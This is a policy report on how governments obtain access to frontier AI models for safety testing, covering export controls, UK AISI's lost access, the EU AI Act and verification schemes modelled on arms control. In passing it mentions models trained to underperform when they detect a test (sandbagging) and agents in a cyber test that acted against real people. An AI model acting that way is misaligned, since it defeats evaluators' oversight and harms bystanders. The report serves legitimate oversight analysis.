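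Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the underlying paper at Anthropic's request, thought the evidence was weak. Fable 5 had refused to review code for security problems but agreed to fix the same code, and the researchers then turned the fixes into test scripts by hand in several steps. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, she argued that a model cannot lose this ability without becoming worse at fixing bugs. News broke on 26 June that the Commerce Department had let a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again.

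The controls also affected allies. Australian researchers and companies lost access, and the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to a parliamentary inquiry cited the episode to argue for domestic computing and models. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 at some point in the summer, so the June controls did not shut it out permanently, but it had another problem with the next version. The sequence below separates on-the-record confirmations from claims that rest on unnamed sources.

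| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June | United States restricts foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | On the record |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI | On the record, from UK AISI's director and Anthropic |
| Reported 24 September | White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies have tested them | Two unnamed sources, then an unnamed British official |
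| Reported 11 October | White House drops the request | Newspaper report without official American confirmation |
| 12 October | Britain's AI minister says UK AISI is testing the latest models | On the record |
| 1 December | UK AISI publishes tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | On the record |

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of American organisations could use it. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic's reason for the restriction is unclear. Bloomberg reported that the company gave the institute no explanation. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials told the Financial Times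 they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

The White House request would explain Anthropic's decision, but the public evidence for the request is thinner. Politico cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to CNA. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried. Support from an official in each government is fairly good evidence that some request existed. Their statements do not establish when the White House made it or whether it caused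 Anthropic's decision more than three weeks earlier.

British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to models beyond Mythos 5.1. The institute's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits the claimed American policy, because American officials could have seen it first.

The reversal is also partly inferred. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says that The Telegraph reported it on 11 October, and that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. The next day the minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he named only one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, so his example does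 not show whether the request had ended. The December results are better evidence that it had ended for OpenAI. It remains unclear whether UK AISI has ever received Mythos 5.1.

### Depending on two permissions

Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The summit may well have helped, but it does not entitle UK AISI to test the next model.

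Needing two permissions makes gaps likely. Suppose a company agrees to early testing for nine models in ten, and its government separately allows nine in ten. UK AISI would then see 81% of the models and have only a 12% chance of seeing all of the next ten. In practice the two decisions are linked. Anthropic seems to have gone along with a request that, as far as anyone has reported, was not a legal order. A company with much at stake in Washington has little reason to resist on behalf of a foreign tester.

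American officials are most likely to hold back a model because they think it is dangerous, so UK AISI would tend to miss the models it most needs to see. Its published record might then make AI progress look slower than it is.

A government that tests second may have little or no time with a model before its release. The June executive order lets the American government examine a model for up to 30 days before other partners get it. If the company released the model right after those 30 days, British testers would get it no earlier than the public. UK AISI can reduce this problem by building its tests in advance. The Zero Energy test took five months to make, but GPT-6.2 Astra usually solved it in less than a day, and the institute can run many attempts at once. A week would be enough to repeat a finished test on a new model, but probably not to notice a new kind of misbehaviour and design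 a test for it.

The American government's stated reason deserves some weight. A model that finds thousands of software flaws is dangerous to share until someone has patched them, and testers can make mistakes. In August, UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing only around the end of September. Even with access to Mythos 5.1, it could not have run its riskiest tests on the model for much of September. Nobody has reported that the incident influenced Washington, but it can't have strengthened Britain's case.

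Dependence on companies could also make UK AISI timid, as METR has admitted about some of its own work. There is little sign of that so far. UK AISI published its unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after the reports of the White House request, when it had good reason to avoid upsetting OpenAI.

### A legal right to test

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's agreement. The Commission can do this to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate risks on a European scale, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

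Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses to give it access to a model for evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion, far more than the staff time for an evaluation would cost.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used this power yet. Four months is a short time for a formal procedure that begins with requests for documents. The Act allows the Commission to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it asks for access. A company that expects to lose a formal dispute may cooperate at that stage, and outsiders might never hear of it.

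The Commission's power under Article 92 has limits that would have mattered in September. It allows the Commission to investigate models, but not to routinely examine every model before release. The Act covers models placed on the European market, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A model offered this way could fall outside the Commission's reach however capable it was at hacking, at least until a European customer could buy it.

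Testing is harder to arrange when the two governments disagree. If the Commission demanded access to a model under American export controls, as Mythos 5 was in June, the developer might have to choose between a European fine and a breach of those controls. It could avoid both by withdrawing the model from Europe. The Commission's leverage therefore depends roughly on how much the European market is worth to the company. That is a great deal, but less than the company's home government can threaten.

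Australia is considering a similar approach. On 10 November its government proposed rules that would require frontier AI companies operating there to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, with a new regulator to enforce them. A parliamentary committee has since recommended embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), companies training models abroad might meet the requirement through the network of national AI safety institutes. None of these proposals is law yet. Using the network would save Australia from building a large testing body of its own, but it would make the country dependent on the institutes that have access, including Britain's.

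### Testing published weights

A government can download an open-weight model without anyone's consent. CAISI and UK AISI have studied Chinese models this way. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V3.1 and then Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's and still behind the leading American models.

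In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested its successor, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the release date as 16 July and says the weights were due by 27 July, so the testing took place before Moonshot had published the weights. The testers presumably used a hosted version, as an ordinary customer could, in which case whoever ran it could have read their prompts.

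Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten in April, but the difference is not statistically significant. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a separate set of 41 tasks on exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved a full exploit, while the leading American models did so in 20. This second comparison is much more informative because the difference is large enough to leave no real doubt that a gap exists.

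In another comparison that July, UK AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to use for an attack. A 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

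Testers who have a model's published weights can fine-tune it and read its activations, besides prompting it, and can do so on an isolated machine where the developer sees nothing. In October 2026, UK AISI used such access to test open-weight protein models whose developers had left risky data out of the training. It found that leaving out the data worked as a safeguard but that fine-tuning might undo it. A foreign government that wanted to run the same test on a closed American model would have to persuade the company to let it fine-tune the model.

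Testing a foreign model by downloading its published weights also has drawbacks. Anyone else can download the weights before a government finishes its tests, so its findings cannot prevent a release. Developers decide what to publish, and a Chinese company could keep its most capable model closed. An uninvited tester may not be impartial either. CAISI, for example, belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in showing that American models lead. A third country can check the results by downloading the same weights, provided the testers publish enough of their tasks.

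### Joint exercises and tests from the Chinese side

The testing bodies also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a joint exercise that UK AISI described in July 2025, members tried out methods for testing agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. The network then worked on shared principles for evaluation and met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice.

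The exercises deal mainly with method and give no member a right to another country's secret models. They still matter for access, because an institute can rely on another institute's results only if it knows how they were produced. In UK AISI's tests, models kept completing more steps of The Last Ones as their token budget grew. Two institutes that gave the same model 10 million and 100 million tokens would therefore report different abilities, though both reports would be correct.

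With an agreed method, a country that loses access to a model could ask another to run its tests. If Britain and the United States had done this in September, CAISI could have run UK AISI's ranges on Mythos 5.1 and passed on the scores while the model stayed under American control. Britain would have had to trust CAISI's account, and CAISI's staff would have seen the British tests. Allies could probably accept both conditions.

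It is unclear whether any Chinese agency has tested American models in the way CAISI tests Chinese ones. There is no technical barrier to testing open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. For closed models, if Anthropic's complaint about 24,000 fraudulent accounts is true, determined Chinese users can probably send Claude millions of prompts. A Chinese agency could run black-box tests through accounts like these, but it would be testing the public version with the filters on and would learn little about what the model can do without them. The accounts would also give it no access to a model such as Mythos 5.1, which only selected American organisations can use.

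## Which access arrangements could work between rival states

The United States and China each build models that the other has reason to fear, but they lack the shared staff and joint tests that helped Britain get access to American models. If they agreed to test their most capable models, each would want to check the other's compliance because neither could rely on the other's word. No arrangement that researchers have tried would satisfy both sides by itself. Secure enclaves come closest in principle, but both states would have to trust the chips that the enclaves depend on.

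### Five tests for an arrangement

Rivalry between the two sides changes the problem in five main ways, and each suggests a test:

1. *Self-enforcement.* No court can compel both states. Does the arrangement still protect each side if the other breaks its promises?
2. *Secrecy.* An intelligence service may be working with the inspector. Would the weights and training methods stay secret anyway?
3. *Authenticity.* The host controls the building, the network and the staff, so it can present a different model. Would the inspector find out?
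4. *Proof.* The inspector has to convince officials and legislators at home, some of whom may want the agreement to fail. Could they check the evidence themselves?
5. *Disclosure.* A hacking score tells a rival how strong a potential weapon is, and a list of failed safeguards tells it how to get past them. The questions also show what the inspecting state knows. Would each side learn only what they had agreed to share?

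The table shows how five arrangements fare against these tests. The verdicts are judgements, not experimental results, because nobody has tried these arrangements between rival states. "Government testing" here means that each state tests its own companies' models and reports the results to the other.

| | Self-enforcement | Secrecy | Authenticity | Proof | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted interface | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
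| Reviewed queries | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Secure enclave | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the hardware holds |
| Embedded evaluators | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Government testing | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |

With a *hosted interface*, the holder can cut the connection at any time, but it cannot take back answers the rival has already collected. A cap on total output protects the weights even from a state, though it does little against distillation. The rival's inspector cannot tell which model is answering, so she has no firm evidence to give officials at home. The holder can read all her questions, and she sees full answers instead of an agreed score.

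*Reviewed queries* need little enforcement because the holder approves each result before releasing it. They reveal few secrets if the results are small and the reviewers are careful. But the holder also chooses the data and runs the code, so the inspector cannot verify that the data are genuine or prove it to anyone else. She receives only a summary, and the holder can tell from her queries what she wanted to know.

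A *secure enclave* runs only the code that both states have agreed on, with no need for a court to enforce this. Each side learns only the agreed score unless the hardware fails, in which case neither has a remedy. The weights are safest on the holder's premises, but the holder's engineers could attack the chip there to get the inspector's test questions. If the machine is in the inspector's country, the inspector's engineers could attack it to get the weights. The chip's signed attestation identifies the model file that the enclave tested, but does not show whether the holder uses the same file elsewhere. Officials can check the signature themselves, although Chinese officials might not trust one from an American chip.

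*Embedded evaluators* can take secrets home, and their government may protect or reward them for doing so. They have the best chance of noticing a substituted model, since they can compare records and question staff, but a prepared host could still mislead them. Officials will probably believe their own inspectors more readily than a foreign company's documents, but they cannot repeat the inspectors' observations themselves. Each side also learns things the other had not agreed to share, because the evaluators see how the company works and the company can infer from their questions what they suspect.

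*Government testing* involves no foreign access, so it protects secrets and needs no enforcement. But without access, a rival cannot check which model the government tested or whether its report is true. Each government decides how much to disclose, though a rival can infer something about a model's strength even from a score alone.

### Three precedents from arms control

Weapons inspectors have faced similar problems for decades. Three precedents address different parts of these problems: how to search a site without seeing its secrets, how to measure a secret object, and how to agree on a measurement before a treaty depends on it.

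#### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. International inspectors carry it out, and the requesting state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. The host must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but can use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

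The inspectors see buildings, equipment and selected records. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover displays and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products, so a company does not have to reveal the rest of its recipe. If a site has many sensitive buildings, the host can ask the inspectors to choose some of them to enter. The host doesn't know which ones they will pick, so hiding something in any of them is risky.

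The Convention also addresses cheating by letting inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site while they negotiate access, and by requiring a host that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. But the procedure has not been tested against a state determined to cheat, because states have only practised challenge inspections and, as far as the public record shows, have never requested a real one.

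An AI inspection could use the covered displays, yes-or-no analysis and random choice of rooms from chemical inspections. The timing would not work, because a chemical plant is hard to clear in four and a half days without leaving residue, but a one-terabyte model can cross a 100-gigabit-per-second network link in 80 seconds. Inspectors would have to monitor every network cable as well as the gate. They also have no list of forbidden weights to compare with a file, so they would have to run the model to learn whether it is dangerous.

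#### The UK–Norway trials

In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a warhead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help such a country build a bomb, so Norwegian inspectors could not simply look inside the warhead. NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation that took part, divides the work into managed access and "information barriers".

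An information barrier is a device that gives someone the result of a measurement without showing them the underlying data. In a warhead inspection, a detector records the radiation from a closed container. That recording could reveal details of the weapon's design, so the barrier checks it internally against an agreed criterion, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium, and shows only a green or red light.

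The host fears that the device secretly stores the recording, and the inspectors fear that it always shows green. The two sides can reduce this distrust by designing the device together and selecting at random which copy to use. If the host doctored one of ten supposedly identical devices, and the inspectors randomly picked one to use and took the other nine apart, the fraud would succeed only one time in ten.

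The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported to a United Nations conference on its main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009. The two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing a fictional nuclear-armed state while British inspectors followed a mock weapon through dismantling. The inspectors saw containers, rooms and seals. The mock weapon held a radioactive cobalt source instead of plutonium, so a mistake could not have exposed a real design. The enclave rehearsal with GPT-2 also put no real secrets at risk, which makes both exercises weaker evidence of how such arrangements would work when real secrets are involved.

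Tags and seals let the inspectors check that nobody had swapped the container between stages, but not that the first container had held a real warhead. Norway's defence research establishment, FFI, calls this the "initialisation problem" (FFI 2010). A company that submits one model for testing and uses another creates much the same problem.

AI models are harder to inspect than warheads for two reasons. A company can keep copies of a model after inspectors have sealed one, so seals would have to cover every machine that could run it. A developer can also train a model to do badly when it detects a test, whereas a warhead emits the same radiation whether or not it is being inspected. An information barrier for AI would therefore need an active procedure, such as briefly fine-tuning the model before the test, instead of a passive measurement.

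*The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (2015) describes how Britain and Norway kept working on managed access, information barriers and confidence in verification after 2010. Their trials show that engineers can design such procedures, but because the two countries are NATO allies, the trials are weak evidence that rivals would accept them.

#### The Joint Verification Experiment

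The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it for years, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* explains that disagreement over how to verify explosions was delaying ratification. In 1987, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help resolve the disagreement.

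The United States and the Soviet Union arranged two nuclear explosions in 1988, one in Nevada on 17 August and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both sides measured the yield of each explosion on site. The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses show how quickly it shortens. A stronger explosion crushes it faster. The Soviet side favoured seismic measurements, which it could make from a distance.

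The visitors saw the test site, the drilling and the measurements, but not the inside of the other side's bomb. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and "nonintrusive". The White House was promoting CORRTEX as its preferred method, so its assessment was not neutral.

The experiment was designed to test whether the instruments worked, not to catch cheating, and each side could compare its readings with the other's for the same explosion. This took a lot of trust and money. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* puts the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million and reports that its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitors. The Soviet side also let an American team use its own rig to drill at Semipalatinsk. The two countries agreed on a new verification protocol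 in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

The United States and China could start with models that both can already download. American and Chinese testers could each run the same test on an open American model and an open Chinese one, then look for the cause of any differences between their results. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and the work would cost relatively little.

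Even so, a shared exam for AI models would settle less than the 1988 nuclear explosions did, because yield is a single physical quantity that distant seismographs can also measure. A model's ability depends on the prompts, tools and number of tokens it is given, and no outside instrument can measure an unreleased model.

### What the literature relies on

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus more on computing equipment than on testing models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting forbidden training runs or data centres. A state could use five without its rival's permission: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, and monitoring of energy use, customs records and financial transactions. Three involve inspecting data centres, chip factories or AI developers, and two use chips that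 report their location or forbidden activity.

None of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe consists of testing a model. The closest is a developer inspection, in which inspectors interview staff, audit documents and training records, and possibly review code. They also explain how states might evade the methods. For example, a state could put a data centre inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use, or pump the centre's heat into a large body of water. They expect a combination of imperfect methods to catch more than any single method would.

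*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If one layer fails, the others may still reveal a violation. The framework draws on the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency and shares one of its difficulties, which is that ambiguous results can be slow and expensive to resolve. Nuclear inspectors, for example, may have to count the material again. Many of the chip-based tools do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attacks.

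In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of what states could verify and when. They think states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. States can already share knowledge about AI risks if the sender can tolerate possible misuse. They think detailed rules for AI weapons would be much harder to verify, even after those five years.

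Under their main scheme, states would install simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres and build a "mutually verified data center", whose equipment both sides have checked and which can process secrets without revealing them. One way to combine these would be for the hardware to record fingerprints of the models that ordinary data centres run. Testers would then examine a model in the shared centre and compare its fingerprint with those records. This would address the gap left by an enclave, which doesn't show whether the tested model is the one in use.

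| | Models | Chips | Sites | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Only training records and possibly code | Location and activity reports | Central, from inspections and from the air | Whistleblowers and interviews |
| Baker and colleagues | Not a separate layer | Three of six layers | Where the monitored chips are | Three of six layers |
| Harack and colleagues | Tests in a trusted centre | Central | One shared data centre, plus ordinary ones | Supporting role |

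Harack and colleagues focus on chips because hardware is physical and therefore easier to control than data or algorithms. This is a strong argument for limiting the size of training runs, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement's inspectors would mostly need to know how much computing a state was using, not how well each model performed.

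Counting chips is not enough to check compliance with a rule about what models can do. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers may spread training over many small data centres. Under those assumptions, the same number of chips could produce a much more capable model each year, so counting them would help inspectors find models but not judge what they can do. Testing is also difficult, and Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, "aggregate models" and distillation through data among its open-ended challenges.

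How soon these arrangements could start depends partly on how much intrusion states accept. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace technical tools that nobody has built yet. Relying on inspections would allow an earlier start, but it would bring foreign inspectors closer to the secrets the tools would have protected.

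Researchers from the two countries have also begun to work on the question together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers research on verification suitable for such cooperation. A joint search for flaws in an enclave, for example, could help both states without revealing either one's best model.

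### An agreement between two states

Suppose states A and B agree that any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks must pass a safety test before its developer uses it widely. A developer in state A has a new model that solves 60%. State A wants to avoid the delay, so it conceals the new model and declares an older one that solves 40%. State B has 200 secret tasks of its own and tries each arrangement in turn.

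Through a *hosted interface*, B sends its tasks and gets correct solutions to 80 of them. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200}} \approx 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

so the result looks safely below the threshold. Using 800 tasks would halve the margin, but B would still be measuring the wrong model. It has also shown A its tasks.

With *reviewed queries*, State B writes code that counts successes in the developer's own test records. State A approves the code, runs it on the older model's records and reports a 40% success rate. State B could also ask for the total computing time and compare it with an outside estimate of the site's electricity use. Such estimates may reveal a large hidden training run, but are probably too coarse to show which model was tested.

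A *secure enclave* keeps B's tasks secret. The score still comes out at 40%, because A loaded the older model, and the attestation correctly identifies that file. B now has a fingerprint to look for elsewhere. Suppose A has 5,000 declared servers and the new model runs on 100 of them. If inspectors could check the fingerprints on 150 randomly chosen servers, the chance of finding at least one copy of the new model would be about

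$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{150} \approx 95\%$$

The check works only if State A has no time to change the files beforehand and trusts the fingerprinting tool not to copy them. If the new model runs only at an undeclared site, the check cannot detect it.

State A might instead train the new model to fail before submitting it. If both states agreed, fine-tuning the model inside the enclave could restore its performance, as it did with Cedar in the sandbagging game. But A would have to accept a procedure meant to bring out a dangerous ability, and B would learn roughly how strong that ability is.

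*Embedded evaluators* from B might discover the new model within days, from an internal document or a remark by an engineer. They would also learn how the developer built it. That knowledge could be worth billions to B, far more than any penalty A could impose on them, so the deterrence condition for private evaluators would not hold. A would therefore probably confine them to a few rooms and selected records. Engineers in A might also risk prosecution for talking to foreign officials, a risk Anthropic's staff do not face when they talk to METR.

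With *government testing*, A's own agency examines the new model in depth and learns its true score, but tells B only about the older one. B can check this claim if the developer later releases the new model. Suppose the public version, with its filters on, solves 55% of B's tasks. Filters normally lower a score, and the 15-point gap is too large to be chance, so B would have good evidence that A had declared the wrong model. But B would get this evidence only after the release, and would get none if A used the model only for its own intelligence service.

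The two states could combine these arrangements. A's agency could do the deep testing, an enclave could give B the model's score on B's secret tasks, and inspectors could check fingerprints on randomly chosen servers. B would still have to search for undeclared data centres with satellites, customs records and spies. That search is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a model needs far less hardware to run than to train.

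### The United States–China dialogue

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk, but not to let each other examine their AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. China announced the plan for talks as a formal outcome of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement.

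In September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments confirmed a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The United States promised the next exchange "by November" and China promised it "in November". They also used different names, since the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "AI".

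Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would not require sharing models, since each side could run the other's tests on its own systems and keep the results secret. Sharing methods could still be a useful first step, much as the 1988 experiment settled how to measure an explosion before the treaty took effect.

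Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

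By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or published any testing methods it had received. The public terms give neither country a right to query, inspect or test the other's models. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the September agreement has no enforcement or verification mechanisms and describes it as a confidence-building measure, not arms control.

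A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting restricts remote access to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule concerns chips, not research on American models, but a government that restricts rented computing power is unlikely to welcome a research interface for Chinese inspectors soon.

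Even the incident channel may carry little information at first. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. China's government has more power over its companies, but it has spread AI oversight across several agencies, some of which lack technical capacity. Many of the country's best-qualified experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' most advanced models or internal logs. Both governments would therefore have to improve access at home before they could tell each other much.
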